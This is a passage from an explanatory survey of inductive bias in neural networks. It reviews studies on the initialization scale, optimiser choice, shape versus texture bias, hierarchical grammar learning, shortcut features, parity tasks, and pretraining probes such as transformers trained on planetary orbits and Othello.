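The random starting weights are also part of the training procedure. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scale of these weights affects the final network. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from 25 starting scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten random seeds for each. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. The table shows the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, in percentage points.

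| Training procedure | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong L2 penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Training SGD at the low learning rate for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 left the spread almost unchanged. A well-tuned SGD procedure with a high learning rate, momentum, an L2 penalty and altered copies of the images reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

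In a network with only two weights, f(x) = abx, the starting weights can have a lasting effect because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, just as it keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant in the ReLU network with one hidden neuron. If fitting the data requires ab = 1, training from a = 2 and b = 0 ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, while training from two equal small positive weights ends at a = b = 1. An L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks a² − b² in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the difference between the two runs gradually disappears.

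Das and colleagues extend this reasoning to estimate how quickly different procedures erase the effect of the starting scale. The effect of SGD's randomness accumulates as the sum of η²/b over all steps, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The effect of an L2 penalty of strength λ accumulates as the sum of λη, and Adam's as the sum of η. Plain SGD is so slow because η is small, which makes η² far smaller. At the low learning rate with batches of 128, SGD's sum is only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With an L2 penalty, a sum of 0.94 still left a spread of 17.4 points, but a sum of 4.7 reduced it to below one point. They present these sums as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about real networks.

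They conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training and not from the random network. This conclusion may be too strong. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values after each convolution and so largely cancels the scale of its weights. Large starting weights therefore barely change the function that the network computes at first, but they make each training step change the direction of the weights less. The experiment shows clearly that the starting scale can affect training for a very long time, but it is a less direct test of whether the prior over functions, as Mingard and colleagues measured it, survives training.

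### Simple statistics first

Networks also learn some properties of their data before others. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1. In class A the two numbers are always equal, and in class B they are always opposite. If both pairs in each class are equally common, each number averages zero in both classes, so the averages don't distinguish the classes. The average product of the two numbers is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a network has to use their correlation. With three numbers and a label that depends on the product of all three, even the correlations between pairs don't help.

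*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) found that image classifiers, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, initially rely on averages and pairwise correlations and use more complicated statistics only later. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose and colleagues, 2024) tested this on artificial data that matched only the simple statistics of the real data. Networks trained on the real data became good at classifying the artificial data early in training and later lost this ability. The paper also found a similar order in language models, where the simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences.

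This description of the order of learning is informal, but it is more specific than "simple functions first" because we can measure a dataset's statistics before training. It also implies that the bias depends on the data, since the same network will learn only averages on one dataset and need more complicated statistics on another.

In language models, the choice of data seems to matter more than the choice among modern optimisers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained models of up to 4.5 billion parameters on web text with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon but not SGD. They compared the models' losses on thousands of small batches of new web text. For the 124-million-parameter models, the losses from Adam and Muon differed by about 0.07 on nearly every batch, so the same batches had relatively high losses with both optimisers.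 Changing the type of attention or the activation function also shifted the losses almost uniformly. Training on academic papers or code instead of web text changed which batches had relatively high losses, even with the same optimiser.

The agreement weakened on text unlike the training data and didn't clearly appear on random tokens. Averaging over batches may also hide differences on individual tokens. So these optimisers lead to similar predictions where data are plentiful, but the result gives much less evidence about unfamiliar inputs, where an inductive bias has the most influence.

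### Data size, model size and training settings in an image generator

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It learns this by restoring training images to which noise has been added. If it reached the lowest possible training loss, it would reproduce its training images almost exactly. Training must therefore stop before this point for the model to be useful, unlike with classifiers, which can fit every training example and still generalise.

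*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* tests what determines when copying begins. It keeps the architecture and the source of the images (CIFAR-10) fixed and varies the number of training images (2,048 to 16,384), the number of parameters (3 million to 201 million), the batch size (16 to 128) and the learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004). The table shows how each change affected the number of training steps before copying began and the best image quality reached by then.

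| Change | Steps before copying begins | Best quality before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | More, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Fewer | Better |
| Larger batches | Fewer, in proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Fewer, but less than in proportion | Better |

More images and a larger network both improve quality, but they move the start of copying in opposite directions, so no single ratio of network size to data size can predict both quality and when copying starts. Batch size affects quality but has little effect on how many times the model trains on each image before copying begins. Quality also worsened for a while in the middle of training and then recovered. The authors couldn't explain this and didn't see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

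### Searching for the functions a network prefers

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the tasks, so they could find only the biases they had thought to test. Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, instead fix a network and its training method and search for the functions that the network generalises well.

The search uses a second network, the meta-learner, to label every input. The network under study trains on some of these labelled inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. The meta-learner then changes its labels to reduce the errors in those predictions, and the cycle repeats until the meta-learner computes a function that the network under study can learn from a few examples. A constant function would be the easiest to learn, so the search has to require labels that vary. To find further functions, it requires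 each new one to be uncorrelated with those already found.

For linear and kernel regression, the method recovers the biases known from theory, such as a kernel's preference for eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. It also works for networks with no such theory, including spiking networks, which imitate the electrical pulses of neurons.

Dorrell and his co-authors start from an architecture and search for tasks, the reverse of what Teney and colleagues do. Their description comes from the network itself instead of a list of guesses, but it consists of example functions, and someone still has to recognise what these have in common. The functions also depend on the chosen inputs and on what the meta-learner can easily represent, and the repeated training takes a lot of compute for large networks.

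### A faint pixel and a bright one

An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows that the effect of changing the optimiser can reverse when the data change. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit in MNIST, at a position that depended on the digit, so a network could classify the images by the shape of the digit or by the position of the pixel. They trained a small convolutional network on these images and tested it on digits without the pixel. The best test accuracy reached during training was higher with SGD than with Muon when the pixel was faint, but higher with Muon when it was bright.

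Their explanation comes from two-layer linear networks, in which gradient descent from small starting weights learns strong patterns before weak ones, as it does in matrix completion. Idealised Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first. SGD therefore concentrates on the shape if the pixel is faint and on the pixel if it is bright, while Muon learns both in either case.

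This also helps to reconcile the experiment with one by Vasudeva and colleagues, who marked digits with a coloured patch and swapped the colours in the test set. Training with Adam gave 86% accuracy on the test images, and training with SGD gave 66.6%. A conspicuous patch is the kind of feature that SGD would learn first. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam can instead do worse than SGD when the misleading feature is faint.

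An idealised version of the pixel experiment shows why nobody can divide a bias into separate shares for the optimiser and the data. Suppose we stop training early, when SGD has learned only the stronger pattern and Muon has learned equal amounts of both. The table shows how much each network relies on shape.

| Optimiser | Faint pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100% | 0% |
| Muon | 50% | 50% |

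Switching from Muon with a bright pixel to SGD with a faint one raises the reliance on shape by 50 points. If we change the optimiser first, reliance falls by 50 points, then rises by 100 when we change the data. If we change the data first, reliance stays the same, then rises by 50 when we change the optimiser. The optimiser's contribution is therefore −50 or +50, depending on the order. The average of the two is zero, even though switching optimisers changes the result by 50 points with either pixel.

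Giving the architecture, the optimiser and the data separate shares of the effect would make sense only if changing one had the same effect whatever the other settings were. But the optimiser's effect also depends on the architecture, since SGD beats Adam on Ruan and colleagues' convolutional network and loses to it on their transformer. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), SGD with momentum and Muon both reached about 91.5% accuracy with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but on a language model with 1.34 billion parameters, SGD's validation loss was 6.22 and Muon's was 3.22. Both the architecture and the data changed between those two tests, so they don't show which of the two made the optimiser matter.

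## Training sets that fit more than one rule

A network trained on the digits with an added pixel could classify its training images in two ways. Many studies of inductive bias use a stricter version of this design. Researchers train a network on data that two rules fit equally well, then test it on inputs where the rules give different answers. If the network's outputs consistently match one rule, that is evidence of an inductive bias.

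English questions are a simple example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" whether we move the first verb or the main verb to the front, because the sentence has only one verb. The two rules give different questions for "The dog that has barked is hungry". Moving the main verb gives "Is the dog that has barked hungry?", while moving the first verb gives "Has the dog that barked is hungry?" A network that always follows the first-verb rule gets every such sentence wrong, so an accuracy of 0% is as informative as 100% about which rule the network follows.

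A network might follow one rule only because it can't learn the other. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested for this by also training networks on questions that fit only one of the rules. Both kinds of network they tested learned whichever rule the data supported. The networks were therefore showing a preference on ambiguous data, or what Wilson calls a soft bias.

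### Shape against texture

In most photographs, an object's shape and texture indicate the same category. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with style transfer, which redraws one image in the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 such images to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time, with the widely used ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

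This preference depends heavily on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time. The original photographs don't require a network to learn overall shapes. A network limited to 9 × 9 pixel patches included the right category in its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs, but only 10% of the redrawn images.

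Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found another cause of texture bias in the way training photographs are prepared. Standard training uses random crops that can cover as little as 8% of an image and often cut off part of an object's outline. The researchers trained ResNet-50 with larger crops and with images altered in other ways, adding one change at a time.

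| Training | Shape answers | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Also distort colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Also blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Also add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also keep at least 64% of the image in each crop | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also alter images more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Also train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The percentages of shape answers exclude images that the network assigned to neither category. With standard training, it chose the shape category for 11.7% of all images and the texture category for 48.4%, so the 19.5% figure covers only about three-fifths of the images. After all the changes, it chose shape for 38.3% and texture for 23.3%. The network had therefore become better at recognising shapes, as well as less likely to give texture answers. It also did better on hand-drawn sketches, but its accuracy on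 ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images with conflicting shapes and textures, labeled by either shape or texture. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The texture preference of networks trained on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn.

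### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conflict images favour texture answers. Style transfer copies colours and small shapes along with the texture, and applies them to the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape.

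Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, rather than putting two features in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress shape, they cut each image into tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. The table shows the accuracy of each network, and of the 20 human participants, as a percentage of their accuracy on the original images.

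| | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained to match images with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

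The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter suppressed texture, but only 28% when the tiles broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Better training made the same ResNet-50 architecture much less dependent on local shape, but EfficientNet, another convolutional network, still depended on it heavily.

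The two tests can give the same network opposite labels. Suppose a network gives a category 1 point for a matching outline, 3 for matching small shapes such as eyes and ears, and 1 for matching fine texture. It recognises an object if a category gets at least 3 points.

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its texture smoothed away | 4 | 0 | Cat |
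| Cat cut into small, shuffled tiles | 1 | 0 | None |
| Outline of a cat, with small shapes and texture from an elephant | 1 | 4 | Elephant |

The conflict image makes this network look biased towards texture, while the smoothed and shuffled images make it look dependent on local shape. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the conflict image tests which features determine the network's answer when they conflict, while the smoothed and shuffled images test how well it performs without one of them.

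The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture filled with small bottles is a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues limit texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the shapes of an object's parts as local shape, which includes some of what Geirhos and colleagues call texture. Both sets of results fit a network that relies more on small regions than on the overall outline.

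The suppression test is also uneven, because it removes more shape than texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network. The experiment is good evidence that local shape matters, but weaker evidence that texture matters little.

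### First verb or main verb

The question task comes from a debate about how children learn language. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules, yet every child learns to move the main verb. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules, which depend on how words group into phrases. The first-verb rule is linear because it depends only on word order.

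McCoy and colleagues looked for such a bias in three types of recurrent network (SRN, GRU and LSTM) with different forms of attention, and trained 100 copies of each network. They also used a second task, putting sentences into the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "My zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, but "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The table shows how often some of the networks followed the hierarchical rule on sentences where the two rules give different results.

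| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU without attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU with attention based on position | 78% | 0% |
| SRN with attention based on content | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM with attention based on position | 5% | 0% |
| GRU built around the correct grammatical tree | 99% | 94% |

These figures are medians, and individual copies varied widely. The SRN in the table scored from 17% to 90% on questions, depending on the random seed. Two of the networks without trees looked hierarchical on questions, but both followed the linear rule on tense. Only the network with the correct tree built into its structure was hierarchical on both tasks, and it lost its hierarchical bias when McCoy and colleagues gave it incorrect trees. They concluded that generalising as people do may require an architecture that contains grammatical structure.

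Early experiments with transformers seemed to support this conclusion, because those networks also followed the linear rules. But the researchers had stopped training once accuracy on ambiguous sentences stopped improving. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers for 300,000 steps. On tasks where earlier studies had reported less than 20% accuracy, average accuracy rose to 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. The same network can therefore appear to follow a linear rule at one point in training and a hierarchical rule later. Networks of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed to learn it.

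### Objective and training data

The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on question formation, tense and similar tasks. Language modelling trains the network to predict every word of the original sentence and the answer, while the other objectives train it to predict only the answer or part of it. Only language modelling gave consistently high accuracy on sentences where the rules give different answers. On English questions it averaged about 75%, while the best alternative reached 60% even after the researchers tried different network sizes. That alternative used the same kind of transformer and differed only in that it was not trained to predict the words of the original sentence.

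Ahuja and colleagues then returned to recurrent networks and found that a GRU without any tree structure learned the main-verb rule when they trained it as a language model, but not when they trained it only to produce the question. This weakens the earlier conclusion that the architecture must contain grammatical structure, at least for questions. McCoy and colleagues had varied the architecture in many ways but kept the same training objective.

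A network can also contain both rules. After 15,000 steps, one transformer answered 30% of the separating questions correctly. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of its attention heads and got a smaller network that answered all of them correctly. Switching off other heads left a network that got them all wrong but was still perfect on ambiguous sentences. They chose the heads using a few separating questions, so the search could have created these behaviours, but the same method failed on random networks. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-verb rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a first-verb network inside the trained one.

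Even the ambiguous training set affects which rule a network learns. Half of its examples are questions, and the rest are sentences that the network has to copy. Some of the copied sentences have a clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." These don't show how to form the question, so the training set still fits both rules. But in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that without such sentences, none of 50 transformers learned the main-verb rule. When all the copied sentences were of this kind, the transformers strongly favoured that rule.

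When the training set contained a mixture of sentences to copy, the result depended on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the separating questions settled at 0% or 100%, while in others it kept rising and falling. Accuracy on ambiguous questions was stable in every run. Qin and colleagues also found that networks needed many different sentence structures to learn a general rule, and tended to memorise individual structures if there were only a few.

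### Why the hierarchical rule might be simpler

Moving the first verb seems simpler than finding the main one, so a simplicity bias might be expected to favour the linear rule. But a language model has to predict whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar can describe many kinds of sentence more briefly. Ahuja and colleagues tested this explanation on subject-verb agreement. They wrote grammars by hand and gave each a score:

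score = log P(grammar) + log P(training sentences | grammar)

The first term is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the sentences closely. The table shows the scores for two training sets. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
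| List of all the sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any type of word can follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |

For the larger set, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear grammar needed 63. Transformers trained on this set followed the hierarchical rule almost every time. For the smaller set, the grammar with almost no structure had the best score, and transformers trained on it followed neither the hierarchical nor the linear rule clearly more often than the other.

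This account is more precise than "prefers simple rules", because we can calculate the scores before training. But the evidence for it comes from one task and two training sets. The hierarchical grammar also scores better than the linear one on the smaller set, so if we had compared the two directly, we would have predicted a preference that the transformers didn't show.

### Predictive and available features

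Researchers can't easily control how hard each rule is to learn from photographs and sentences, but they can with synthetic data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

In the main experiment, each input is a list of 100 numbers made by adding two patterns. The strength of each pattern is one feature. The "core" feature indicates the right label 90% of the time, and the "shortcut" feature at most 90%. Multiplying the shortcut's pattern by a constant makes the shortcut more available. This adds no information about the label, and an ideal classifier would undo it by dividing by the same constant. The measure of a network's bias is how much more it relies on the shortcut than an ideal classifier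 does.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger pattern. If the shortcut's pattern was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear networks showed little of it, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce it. The result for linear networks depends on having plenty of data. In the earlier regression example, where the only training input was (1, 2), gradient descent gave the larger component twice the weight of the smaller one.

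For very wide ReLU networks with two layers, Hermann and colleagues derived a formula for which feature has more influence. If feature i has size aᵢ, and its average value in the two classes is μᵢ and −μᵢ, the first feature has more influence when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore has more influence when its pattern is more than about 1.24 times as large as the other's. The derivation uses an approximate kernel, assumes that the features vary little within each class, and gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. In the experiments on depth, the shortcut's pattern was 64 times as large.

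Similarly, in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, ResNet-18 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that shape's colour was less predictive. This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection to the conflict images, in which the texture fills the background as well as the object. In photographs of birds, reducing the visible background or removing its colour also made a network rely more on the bird.

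Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when researchers measure it instead of setting it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than another shortcut.

### Noisy parity in two architectures

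Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used parity to control how predictive and how available each feature is. Each feature is a string of d bits, and the label depends on the parity of a hidden half of them. For example, if the hidden bits are the first and third of four, 1011 has even parity because both of those bits are 1. Reversing a feature's parity in some examples makes it less predictive, and adding bits makes it less available. The training and test inputs have the same length, unlike in the tests of length generalisation.

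Paren trained a fully connected network and a transformer on a range of these datasets. The transformer handled noise better, while the fully connected network was better at learning long parities, especially with more data. The transformer learned more slowly when it had more distinct examples. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit parity without noise, after 10,000 training steps or a number of steps proportional to the number of examples.

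| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, proportional steps | Test accuracy, proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 80,000 examples, the transformer was no better than chance after 10,000 steps but perfect after 100,000. As with the grammatical rules, testing too early would have been misleading about what the network could learn. With 8,000 examples, the two procedures used the same number of steps, so the five-point difference in test accuracy roughly shows how much results vary by chance.

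In another dataset, the label could be predicted from five short parities, each right 60% of the time, or from a longer parity that was always right. A majority vote of the five short parities would be right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted almost all the training data but usually failed to use the longer parity if it had ten or more bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected network improved, while the transformer often did worse.

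The better architecture also depended on the amount of data. On a dataset with five features that ranged from short and unreliable to long and reliable, a transformer did best with 8,000 examples, at about 78% accuracy, but fully connected networks did better with larger training sets. We can't attribute these differences to architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and only it used dropout and weight decay, which may have helped it resist noise.

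### Labels that don't carry over

Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test with ResNet-50 on medical and satellite images, using the same standard training. On average, networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the other two groups did. This makes sense, because the colour of tissue can help with a diagnosis, and fields and housing estates often look like textures from above. We therefore can't call ResNet-50 "shape-biased" or "texture-biased" without specifying the training data.

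Training on a second task can also change which rule a network follows. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on ambiguous tense examples together with questions that fit only the main-verb rule. When the sentences in both tasks had a similar form, its accuracy on tense sentences that separate the rules rose from 4% to 99%. But when the tense examples were unambiguous and the questions ambiguous, accuracy on questions stayed at 1%. The researchers suspect that the question data happened to include examples of the agreement needed for tense, and that the network hadn't learned a general preference for hierarchy.

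A label such as "texture-biased" or "hierarchical" is therefore an informal description of how a network, trained in a particular way, behaved on a particular test. We should expect the same behaviour on another test only if we have reason to think that the two tests change the same features in similar ways.

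## How pretraining changes what a model learns next

Pretraining is training a model on a large, general dataset, usually by predicting the next token, before training it for a particular task. The later training, called fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones. As in linear regression, the starting point affects which solution training reaches, so a pretrained model is a learner with its own inductive bias. The function it learns from a small dataset depends largely on its pretraining data.

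In an early study, *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on 20 ambiguous tasks, in which either a grammatical feature or a surface feature could explain the labels. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "ing" and had "the" before "a". Versions pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface features, while the public version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often relied on the grammatical ones.

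Most versions could learn the grammatical features from unambiguous data, so pretraining had changed what they preferred and not only what they could learn. Pretraining also reduced the evidence needed to change that preference. The billion-word version switched to the grammatical features when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface feature, but the million-word version didn't switch even at 1%. The public version was also trained on more kinds of text, so the number of words may not be the only cause.

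### The inductive bias probe

In such tests, researchers have to think of two rules for every task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures whether a pretrained model is biased towards a particular "world model", a description of the hidden states behind the data. In a list of moves from a board game, for example, the state is the position on the board, and different lists of moves can lead to the same position.

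The probe uses many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. Researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and compare its predictions on new inputs. For yes/no outputs they use two measures. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to, and m(x) the model's prediction after fine-tuning. The bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′))

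and the bias towards distinguishing state is

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Both probabilities are averages over the datasets and over pairs of inputs.

Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line. R moves it one step right and L moves it one step left. Each dataset contains two sequences of moves, each with a random label. RRL ends at position 2 and has label a, and RR ends at position 3 and has label b. The table shows what three learners predict for four new sequences. R and RRLRL end at position 2, and RRRL and RLRR end at position 3.

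| Learner | R | RRLRL | RRRL | RLRR | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | a | a | b | b | 1 | 1/2 |
| Goes by the last move | b | a | a | b | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The labels a and b are equal half the time, so even a learner that goes by position has a D-IB of only 1/2. For the learner that goes by the last move, outputs always match on two of the four pairs from different positions and match half the time on the other two, so its D-IB is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The learner that always outputs 0 gives the same output whenever the state is the same, but it never distinguishes different states, so the probe needs both measures.

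Vafa and colleagues rescale the measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The learner that goes by position then scores 1 on both, and the learner that goes by the last move scores 0 and 0.5. A learner that tossed coins would score 0 on R-IB but 1 on D-IB, so a high D-IB means little without a high R-IB.

### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect match). In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because these determine how the planets will move.

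For numerical outputs, the probe measures how closely the model's predictions on one input match those on another, and compares the result with that of an "oracle" that receives the true state. When fine-tuned on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

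They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the force's strength in thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that matches a set of numbers. Five samples of the model's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression did find Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a nearest-neighbour method that received the true state.

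The transformer's predictions don't appear to follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion is less safe, because all five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a search for short formulas can return almost anything if the numbers don't follow one. In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 also mostly did badly when their prompts gave 10 of 450 force values, but the prompts didn't say that the numbers were forces.

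### Adding biases that lead to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of initially random numbers. The transformer therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up when the model predicted many steps ahead.

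They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. They tested what it had learned with linear probes, which measure how well a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches some quantity. The table shows the probes' approximate R² for the force and for the measurements that define the elliptical orbit.

| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
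| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the transformer seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, much as Kepler described orbits, while given two, it seems to compute forces, as Newton did. The version given 100 made better predictions, so choosing the most accurate model would have meant choosing the one closer to Kepler's description than to Newton's.

Restricting the transformer to two positions comes close to building in the answer, though. If F is the force per unit of mass and Δt is a short time step, the next position is approximately

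rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + FΔt²

The transformer can calculate the first two terms from the two visible positions with simple arithmetic, but to predict accurately it also has to compute something very close to the force. Two positions are enough for this only because every sun in this dataset has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the masses vary and can't be worked out from two positions.

Liu and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their transformer on new tasks, so we don't know whether it would generalise according to the Newtonian state. But their result shows that the original failure came partly from the chosen inputs and context length, and not from transformers in general.

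### Othello and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues applied the yes/no version of the probe to the board game Othello and to a line with five positions, like the one in the example above. They pretrained five types of network to predict the next move. After pretraining, each network's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time in Othello and always on the line. They then fine-tuned each network on 100 datasets of 100 examples. The table compares the rescaled scores with and without pretraining. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer networks that, like an LSTM, update a memory at each symbol.

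| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

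On the line, pretraining made every network better at respecting the states, but the pretrained transformer did worse than the others on both measures. In Othello, pretraining made all five networks worse at distinguishing the states, and all except the transformer better at respecting them. None came close to 1 on both measures, even though all five had learned to make legal moves.

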